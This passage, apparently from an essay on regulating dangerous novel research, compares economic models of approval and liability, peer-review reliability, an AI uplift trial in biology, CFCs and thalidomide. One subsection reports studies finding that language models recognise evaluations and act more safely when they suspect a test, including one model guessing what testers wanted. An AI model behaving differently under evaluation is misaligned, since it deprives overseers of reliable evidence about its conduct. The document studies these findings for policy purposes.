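Many cases lie in between, where undoing the activity is possible but costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, assume that the regulator learns the activity's true effect only by letting it start. They prove that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of undoing it exceeds a threshold.

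Suppose a two-year project is equally likely to gain 4 in both years or lose 6 in both years, so that it loses 1 a year on average. If the regulator allows it, it loses 1 on average in the first year. In the second year, the project gains 4 if it gained in the first, and otherwise the regulator pays to undo it. The trial is worth 1 minus half the cost of undoing, so the regulator should allow it if undoing costs less than 2.

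Now suppose that the project either gains 9 or loses 11. It still loses 1 a year on average, but it is worth trying if undoing it costs less than 7. Greater uncertainty makes advance blocking harder to justify, because the possible gain is larger and the regulator can cut off the losses if the project turns out badly. Prior approval rests on the opposite intuition. This result depends entirely on the regulator being able to stop the project. If undoing it costs more than 11, the regulator would leave even the bad project running, and so should have blocked it at the start.

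Relying on withdrawal also has drawbacks. Firms may decline to start useful projects that a regulator might later reverse, or may deliberately make reversal more expensive. American and European regulators approved Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Six years later the American regulator sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour, and by October 2021 the company had begun to integrate the two platforms, which would make a break-up costlier. A laboratory that feared a withdrawal order could similarly send samples to colleagues in a dozen countries.

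Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same concern to a whole economy. Each industry decides when to switch to a new general-purpose technology, such as AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may bring a disaster, after which using it does more harm than good. Some of the industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster has happened, people become more confident that none is coming. An industry should switch when

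yearly gain from switching > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

The chance of disaster falls as years pass without one, so the industries with the least potential for harm should switch first and the most dangerous ones last. In an illustration by Acemoglu and Lensman, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. These assumptions imply that the 20 per cent falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. They also assume that half of the adopters cannot switch back and that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

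Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly. Its potential for damage grows with its power, and most of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a delay now loses little of their total value.

Private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. A uniform tax would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that bars only the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. Such a rule is in effect a temporary default-deny rule based on potential harm rather than novelty.

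### Learning in the laboratory and learning from use

Waiting is worthwhile in that model because knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm becomes visible only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes it more likely that someone will notice.

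Suppose the opening example has no laboratory and the chance that the product is bad rises to 20 per cent. The product's first year is now worth 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would keep it off the market. But if one year of sales reveals whether the product is bad and the regulator can withdraw it, releasing it is worth −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Accepting the first year's expected loss to gain this information is worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad product is below 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent.

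If the regulator cannot withdraw the product, it can still release it to only part of the market. Suppose that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the market the product reaches, and that the chance of a bad product is 18 per cent. The best policy is then to release it to about 46 per cent of the market, even though the release loses money on average in the first year and those users can never give the product up. If the chance of a bad product is 20 per cent, no release is worthwhile.

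So an irreversible technology should wait for laboratory tests if they can reveal its risks. If only use can reveal them, irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, but a pessimistic one may have reason to allow some use that would otherwise be too risky. Gans thinks laboratory screening suits drugs and building materials, whose behaviour changes little outside the laboratory, but works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with a new social-media algorithm. Gans sets catastrophic harms aside, which is reasonable because a regulator cannot learn from use if the first sign of trouble is the catastrophe.

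### Limited testing as a middle course

Developers can learn some of what they would learn from full use, at a fraction of the danger, through a small, controlled release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out how large that release should be. In its model, a developer can give an algorithm to a sample of users before deciding whether to release it fully. A larger sample is more likely to reveal the risks, but each additional user adds less to that chance than the last and exposes society to more harm.

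Suppose a test on 10 per cent of the population would reveal the risks for certain, and a test on 2.5 per cent would reveal them half the time. With plausible costs and benefits, society might prefer the smaller test. A developer who considered the information twice as valuable relative to its cost would choose the larger one. Developers are likely to value the information more highly in this way because they bear little of the harm to others and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, because they are more optimistic than society about the risks.

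Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. It would work here if everyone agreed about the risks, but it can fail when they disagree. Suppose that releasing an algorithm would earn its developer 5, and that society sees a 10 per cent chance of harm worth 100. The expected harm is 10, which exceeds the developer's gain, so society would prefer no release. The developer, however, estimates the chance at 1 per cent. If the regulator charges for harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay only 1 and releases the algorithm.

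The regulator could instead charge in advance for the expected harm, using society's estimate, but the test would still be the wrong size. An optimistic developer thinks a profitable release is more likely than society does, and so tests on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more than pessimists, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the decisions directly, in two stages. First it either allows a full release or requires a limited test. After the test it either allows the full release or orders a withdrawal. This achieves the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what developers believe. Financial regulators use a similar scheme, the "regulatory sandbox", in which firms test products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority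 introduced it in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted it. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 was a voluntary example.

The scheme has a weakness when uncertainty is deep. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs about the risk, and the regulator needs those beliefs to decide whether a test is necessary and how large it should be, so the best policy is only as good as the beliefs. Limited tests also have no value in the model when releases are irreversible, because the results can't inform any later decision.

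For the chemist's self-copying polymer, a limited test might mean sealing a gram in a vessel and later adding river water to the same vessel. This would be a sensible compromise between a ban and unrestricted research, provided that the vessel did not leak. Testing on a small sample of users limits harm because each user adds only a little, but a gram of a self-copying chemical can do as much damage as a tonne.

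### Who investigates the harm

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus ask whether the firm or the regulator should test a product for harm. In their model, the firm has a fixed budget, and whatever it spends on investigating harm reduces its chance of completing the product. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, when it can investigate at its own expense, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or ban the product.

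Suppose a product is worth 1 to its buyers and 1 to the firm, its expected harm is 1.5, and the regulator has investigated and found nothing conclusive. The product should stay on sale, because its total benefit of 2 exceeds the expected harm. But a regulator who considers only consumers compares the harm of 1.5 with the buyers' benefit of 1 and bans it. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that the law should allow a ban without proof only when the expected harm exceeds the total benefit. A global enforcer would be even more inclined to ban than a consumer regulator, because its mandate gives no weight to any benefits.

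When these rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, the firm has no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is below 2, the product stays on sale unless someone proves that it is harmful, so looking for evidence can only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is above 2, the firm needs evidence to avoid a ban. But the regulator ignores the firm's profits and will investigate enough only if fines are as high as possible, and those fines take everything the firm would have earned.

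The threat of a ban can restore the firm's motive to investigate if fines leave it some profit. In simulations by Figueroa and colleagues with a total benefit of 2, the best achievable regime permits bans without proof once the expected harm reaches about 1.65, and the firm then spends 38 per cent of its budget on investigation. When the expected harm is 1.49 or less, the loss from making the regulator act inefficiently exceeds the value of the firm's evidence. These results give some support to Arcuri's argument that default-deny encourages applicants to gather evidence. They also mean that bans without proof can be justified at a somewhat lower expected harm than the simple rule suggests.

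Under pure prior approval, the firm must provide all the evidence and the regulator investigates nothing. The firm earns nothing without evidence, so it spends too much on investigation and too little on development. Suppose the chance of completing the product is proportional to spending on development, and the chance of measuring its harm is proportional to spending on investigation. The firm would divide its budget equally, and would both complete the product and measure its harm only a quarter of the time.

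### Harms too large to pay for

Liability seems to avoid these problems, because people who must pay for all the harm they cause have reason to investigate and take care without asking permission. Henry and colleagues find that full liability works perfectly when the firm also receives the full benefit of its product. When others share in the benefit, full liability makes the firm abandon research too soon, so damages should be lower than the harm. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability.

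Liability is too weak to deter catastrophes. Suppose a laboratory owns $10 million and expects to make $1 million from an experiment that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so the experiment should not go ahead. But a court could take no more than the $10 million, even if the damage were $100 trillion, so the laboratory's expected liability is only $10,000 and it proceeds.

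Compulsory insurance would help with harms that insurers can cover. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which suggests that the insurers do not think they can price these risks. If civilization ended, no one could sue, collect damages or withdraw approval, so only controls applied beforehand could affect the decision to proceed with research that carried this risk.

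Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, show that the argument for approval depends heavily on this ceiling on payment. They compare leaving firms alone, penalising them afterwards, and lenient and strict forms of authorisation. If fines are unlimited, they find that authorisation is unnecessary, and that firms should be left alone when harm is unlikely enough and otherwise face penalties that rise with the danger. If firms can pay only a limited amount, penalties and lenient authorisation do equally well at intermediate levels of expected harm, and strict authorisation is best once harm is sufficiently likely.

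An earlier version, *Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2009), concludes that for activities involving no innovation, the regulator should rely on authorisation alone and never leave firms unregulated. Regulation of innovative industries should be softer because it also discourages research. This result does not settle which rule a global enforcer should use. No one could ever pay for the harm it fears, which favours strict approval, but everything it restricts is research, which favours softer rules. The case for strict approval also depends on harm being likely, and a project that might end civilization is probably very unlikely to do so.

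### When the burden of proof can shift

Strict approval usually places the burden of proof on the applicant. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can do this without driving away applicants who meet the standard. In their model, the regulator cannot inspect an AI system's inner workings and sees only how it performs on a sample of cases. Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on that performance. Ideally, every provider whose system meets the standard would expect to earn more than the fee, and all others would expect to earn less and stay away.

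Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. More exactly, the set of failing performance patterns must be closed and convex (a "credal set" in the field of imprecise probability). Even ordinary checklists violate this condition.

Suppose a standard requires at least 70 per cent on each of two safety tests. One system scores 95 and 50, and another scores 50 and 95, so both fail. A provider who sends each query to one of them at random scores 72.5 on both tests and passes, without improving either system. The regulator can close the loophole by treating all such mixtures as failures, but then it also rejects an honest provider whose single system scores 72.5 on both. It could instead set a standard for the average of the two scores, which is enforceable but would let through systems that do badly on one test.

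Where the condition holds, the scheme can work well. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used photographs of birds in which 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a system could use the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. They set the entry fee at 15 and the maximum licence value at 250. The licence value for a system trained to avoid this shortcut rose to the maximum as evidence accumulated, while a conventionally trained system never earned back its fee.

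The imprecision in this result concerns which systems count as failures, not how likely a catastrophe is, so the result does not help an enforcer whose advisers can only place the chance of ruin within a wide range. The scheme also requires a flaw that shows up in a sample. Someone can photograph thousands of birds, but the chemist cannot collect a sample of rivers in which the polymer did and did not escape control.

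### Products and the end of civilization

Most of these models concern products that do limited harm, so their numerical results do not extend to ruin. They help the enforcer mainly by identifying what the choice between default-permit and default-deny depends on, such as whether anyone can undo a mistake and whether tests reveal the danger in time.

The opening example shows why. If the product's yearly loss were 500 instead of 5, testing it and releasing it when the tests found nothing would be worse than refusing it outright, unless the tests caught more than 98 per cent of bad products. As the possible harm increases, the decision depends more on the accuracy of the tests. The regulator in these models generally knows that accuracy, and also starts with a definite estimate of the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values that determine their adoption path.

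Acemoglu and Lensman also note that their way of subtracting damage from output may not suit existential risk, and they mention two models that do include it. In Charles Jones's model, AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone, and whether to use it depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve life. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk first rises as people grow richer and then falls once they shift enough research towards safety. Neither model includes learning about the danger over time, so neither can be used to work out when waiting for evidence is worthwhile.

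The models also mostly leave out the chance that a refused or delayed project would have averted a catastrophe. Henry and colleagues come closest, because their model allows the benefit to society to be much larger than the firm's profit. They concluded from it that regulators should approve COVID-19 vaccines sooner, keep learning from their use and lift liability.

Finally, in these models, the danger mostly comes at release. In the model by Henry and colleagues, experiments take place under controlled conditions and cost only money. That is reasonable for a pill or an aircraft, but some research could do its damage during the experiment. The enforcer can wait for the chemist's test results if a flask of the polymer is safe to handle, but if a flask is enough to start the disaster, the enforcer has to decide from what people can work out before the polymer exists.

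## How well danger can be recognised before the work is done

The enforcer's reviewers, who issue the permits, may not know which novel research is dangerous. Until a new polymer exists, for example, they know little more than the chemist about what it would do in a river.

Review can become a formality, in which officials approve anything without an obvious fault, or a general ban, in which they stop anything that might worry somebody. Biology has come close to both. Rappert's *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (2014) found that publishers, funders and laboratories had rarely identified any life-science research as "of concern" over the previous ten years. This is only weak evidence that their reviews were a formality, because a perfect reviewer would also flag very little if dangerous work is rare.

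An example nearer to a ban comes from the United States, where a 2025 executive order restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, roughly work that could make a pathogen more harmful. Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, removing them was inappropriate, and the agency's principal deputy director ordered staff to submit the full list for a pause. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants, some for basic studies to find drug and vaccine targets. More than a year later, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all the flagged projects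 were still on hold until the agency wrote its rules and the government set up a review body.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even a fairly good reviewer does badly when dangerous projects are very rare. If 10 of 1 million novel projects are dangerous, a reviewer who stops 30 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the rest will catch 3 dangerous projects, miss 7 and stop about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 16,700 of the stopped projects is dangerous. Approval lowers the chance that a project is dangerous only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 136,000.

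Whether 3 catches are worth 50,000 refusals depends on the size of the disaster, as in the break-even formula above. The enforcer could also try to improve the numbers:

| Arrangement | Dangerous projects stopped (of 10) | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3 | 50,000 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can stop a project | 5.1 | 97,500 |
| Two independent reviewers, who must both agree to stop it | 0.9 | 2,500 |
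| One much better reviewer, who catches 90% and wrongly stops 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| The original reviewer, with a trigger that selects 1,000 projects, 5 of them dangerous | 1.5 | 50 |

Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The figures also depend on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they trained in the same field and overlook the same things. The narrow trigger lets through more dangerous projects than the single reviewer, but it stops only about 33 harmless projects for each dangerous one it stops, compared with nearly 17,000 for the single reviewer. However, someone has to know enough to write such a trigger, and it does not stop the five dangerous projects that fall outside it.

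The 30 per cent catch rate is an assumption. To measure a rate of about that size to within 10 percentage points, the enforcer would have to give its reviewers around 80 projects already known to be dangerous and count how many they stopped. It can't run this test for research that would end civilization, because there aren't 80 known examples.

Researchers have measured how often reviewers agree with one another, which puts an upper limit on how accurate the reviewers can be. If two panels disagree about whether a project is dangerous, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree.

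### Separate panels, same work

The best-known experiments took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how the organisers of the 2014 conference randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26 per cent). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

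The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 for special presentation and the other 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

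Grant reviewers seemed to do even worse. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality, either in their scores or in their written critiques. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

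This result is weaker than it sounds because all 25 applications had won funding, so they came from roughly the top 18 per cent, as *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out. Reviewers who can easily tell a good application from a bad one may still be unable to rank the good ones. Erosheva and colleagues also used data covering the full range of applications, from the NIH and another American organisation, and estimated reliability at above 0.6, where 1 means that scores depend only on the application. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found average values of 0.50 to 0.65 in 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. That is moderate agreement, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

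Better reviewers might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only about 3 per cent of the disagreement to lasting differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring harshly, and much more of it to particular applications being hard to judge. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria to bring only small improvements.

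Discussion can hide how much reviewers disagree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides (Carnes and Pier, 2017), describes four panels that scored overlapping sets of the same 25 applications. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, but agreement between panels ended up slightly below zero. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, so an application's score depended on which panel discussed it.

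All these experiments measured judgements of merit. Danger could be easier to judge, since whether a polymer can copy itself in river water is a more factual question than whether a paper is interesting. But danger is also much rarer, and reviewers seldom find out whether they were right. The experiments' closest measure of danger is the 2021 conference's ethics flags, which reviewers could attach to papers that raised ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not random, but the committees disagreed about most of the papers that either one flagged.

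Agreement among reviewers would not prove them right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references, and so agree perfectly for a bad reason. If nobody recognises a project's danger, every reviewer might approve it.

### Asking experts about danger

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students how likely four real projects were to give others the means to do serious harm. The projects came from iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project on a five-point scale, using a form based on official American guidance.

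For two of the projects, the experts' answers covered four of the five points. The experts disagreed with one another as much as the students did. Their estimates of the share of synthetic biology that could be dangerous in this way ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

Two of eight experts would have stopped a project that used insects to spread a protective virus among crops. American rules require a review committee of at least five people. If experts in general are split in the same proportion, a randomly chosen committee of five has a 24 per cent chance of including nobody who would stop it. One expert in eight would have stopped a project that engineered bacteria to make the drug psilocybin, so the chance for that project is 51 per cent.

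The most worrying result concerns a project to help a fungus evade cockroaches' immune systems, work that someone could adapt to make other pathogens deadlier. The competition's organisers later classed it as a near miss and added new rules because of it. Yet the experts in the study gave it the lowest average risk rating of the four projects, and none of them would have stopped it.

Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects, on which experts are likely to disagree most. Their experts also worked alone and could not question the applicants. Panels' judgments would probably vary less. But a global enforcer would see many borderline projects, because obviously dangerous ones would already be on its list.

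### Testing instead of judging

The enforcer need not rely on opinion when a danger can be tested safely. One such danger is that AI models could help untrained people make a virus. AI models do well on written biology tests, but making a virus also takes practical skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The developers' filters against dangerous questions were switched off in the models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

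Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those without. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

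Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a much larger effect than the trial found, with 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group finishing. A reviewer who relied on these forecasts would have overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models helped. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

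Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Running a similar trial for each of the 50,000 harmless projects stopped in the earlier example would take over a billion hours. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released more capable models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, added tools and more practised users could all make AI help more effective. The trial is also an imperfect guide to a real attempt, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

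The trial was possible only because people had already identified the danger and could use a harmless virus in place of a deadly one. The chemist could similarly make a version of the polymer that needs an ingredient no river contains. Testing it would show whether the copying works, but not what the unrestricted version would do in a river.

### Tests that an AI model can recognise

An AI model, unlike a polymer, may behave differently when it is being tested. If it can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour later.

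Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could distinguish a test prompt from a prompt from ordinary use more than 70 per cent of the time in each of six models. It was given one prompt of each kind, so guessing would succeed half the time. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests, so test awareness may increase as models improve. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". A regulator who reads only what a model writes will therefore miss some of this awareness.

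There is less evidence that awareness changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks for simulated robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it showed suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of episodes that needed a single answer and 6 per cent of those where the model controlled the robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and in 39 per cent when it did not. If it suspected every test and never suspected one in ordinary use, a regulator would measure a rate of 24 per cent when the rate in ordinary use was 39 per cent.

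The difference may have other causes, since the episodes that aroused suspicion may also have had the most obvious hazards. Suspicion also did not always make models careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid anyway, and did so.

### Dangers that people named in advance

People have sometimes recognised a danger long before anyone could produce it. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nearly 12 years before the first atomic bomb. Also in 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". A review panel in 1934 would have been more likely to consult Rutherford than Szilard.

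It would also have had trouble identifying the crucial experiment. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the atoms, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but few physicists took the suggestion seriously until the discovery of fission in 1938. Specialists had taken the key step without recognising it, even though someone had foreseen the general danger.

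Mirror bacteria are a more encouraging example. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators work largely by recognising molecular shapes, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger and called for nobody to make such an organism, a warning covered in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

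Mirror life does not yet exist, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that scientists have already campaigned for a ban or tight restrictions. Nield (2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

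The scientists recognised this danger by reasoning from a known mechanism, without any rule that required approval for novel work. An enforcer could now add mirror bacteria to its list, but deciding what else to include is harder. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports wide agreement that nobody should make the organism but difficulty over where to draw the line, because mirror molecules could make good medicines. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help chemists produce such medicines but also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

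Early warnings can also be wrong. In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported a thick form of water that became known as polywater. In 1969, F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that it might convert ordinary water into more of itself, and urged people to treat it like a deadly virus until it was shown to be safe. A few years later, researchers concluded that polywater was ordinary water containing impurities. Donahoe's warning described a plausible mechanism for a global catastrophe, much like the one for the chemist's polymer, and a cautious enforcer would have had good reason to stop the experiments that disproved the warning.

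Nobody has a full count of such warnings, so these cases cannot establish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. They do show that reviewers could catch some novel dangers if they consulted the right person.

### A danger that everyone missed

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 a General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. CFCs did not burn, had very low toxicity and hardly reacted with anything. Manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foams.

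In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production.

Prior review in 1930 would almost certainly have approved CFCs. Reviewers would have asked whether the gases were poisonous or flammable, and Thomas Midgley, who led their development, could have shown that they were much safer than the refrigerants then in use. No one knew that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and no instrument could measure the tiny amounts of CFCs that would build up in the air. Their stability, one of their main selling points, caused the damage by letting them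 last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

Reviewing the approval of CFCs every ten years would not have helped for a long time. In the early 1970s, James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector he had invented to find a CFC in the air over the Atlantic. He had better data than anyone else, and in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that the CFC posed no conceivable hazard. Molina and Rowland published their warning the following year. It depended on Lovelock's measurements and on recent research into atmospheric chemistry, so an enforcer that slowed novel research might also have delayed the warning.

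A broader rule against the mass release of any synthetic gas that does not break down could have stopped CFCs without anyone knowing about the threat to ozone. The rule's rationale would have been that any harm from such a gas would be worldwide and slow to reverse, which resembles the test that Taleb and colleagues propose. But for more than forty years, the rule's only visible effect would have been to keep people using refrigerators that leaked poisonous or flammable gases. The rule would need to apply to release, since making a flask of CFCs in a laboratory was harmless.

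Withdrawing CFCs worked because the damage built up slowly and people discovered it in time, which was partly luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

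## Laws on medicines, chemicals, foods and drugs that changed or contrast the default

When General Motors developed CFCs, no American law required the company to ask permission before selling them. Legislators have since changed the default for several kinds of new product, often after a scandal, and some products still face opposite defaults in different countries. Comparing these laws shows how companies and officials behave when money and patients' health are at stake. The comparisons are rough because legislatures seldom change only one thing.

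### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and the syrup killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test it. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended its review to as long as 180 days. The applicant therefore had the burden of proof, but could sell the drug if the FDA did not act in time.

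Thalidomide, a sedative, tested this arrangement. German pharmacies had sold it since 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. An American company, William S. Merrell, applied to sell it in September 1960. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She found the safety data inadequate and told the company its application was incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, the 60 days started again. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in long-term users of the drug. She reasoned that such a drug might also harm a fetus, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

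Merrell had still not satisfied Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but only a few in the United States. Most of the American exposure came from trials on people, which the 1938 law hardly regulated. Merrell had given more than 1,000 doctors about 2.5 million tablets to try on their patients.

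Congress used the public alarm to pass stricter amendments in October 1962. A drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, so it stayed off the market if the agency did not respond. Manufacturers had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over human trials.

These amendments might not have stopped thalidomide if the German evidence had come later. Drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, quoted by the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argue that the amendments would not have kept the drug off the American market. Laboratories of the time tested drugs mainly on rodents, and thalidomide rarely causes the same defects in rats and mice as in humans. The new controls on trials would probably have helped more than the new approval rule, since most Americans who took thalidomide got it through trials.

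### Peltzman's missing drugs

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how much the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs. He predicted the number each year from the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because a larger market attracted more research and a drug took about two years to develop before 1962. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is strongly critical of the FDA, his model fitted the years before 1962 well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, counting only drugs containing a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies had introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. On this estimate, the amendments prevented or delayed about 25 new drugs a year.

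Peltzman did not think the missing drugs were mostly useless. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, reports his findings that ineffective drugs were as common after 1962 as before and that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the net cost of withheld drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death.

Critics objected, among other things, that Peltzman relied partly on doctors and hospitals to reveal which drugs worked, assuming they would soon abandon the useless ones. The amendments had also ordered the FDA to check the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on nearly all of about 3,400 such products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, including many that doctors had prescribed for years.

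A simple count also gives equal weight to a cure and a minor variation. New combinations and duplicates of existing drugs fell from 298 a year to 94, or by about 68 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for new compounds. This is some evidence that the law discouraged the least valuable products most, though the fall in new compounds was also large.

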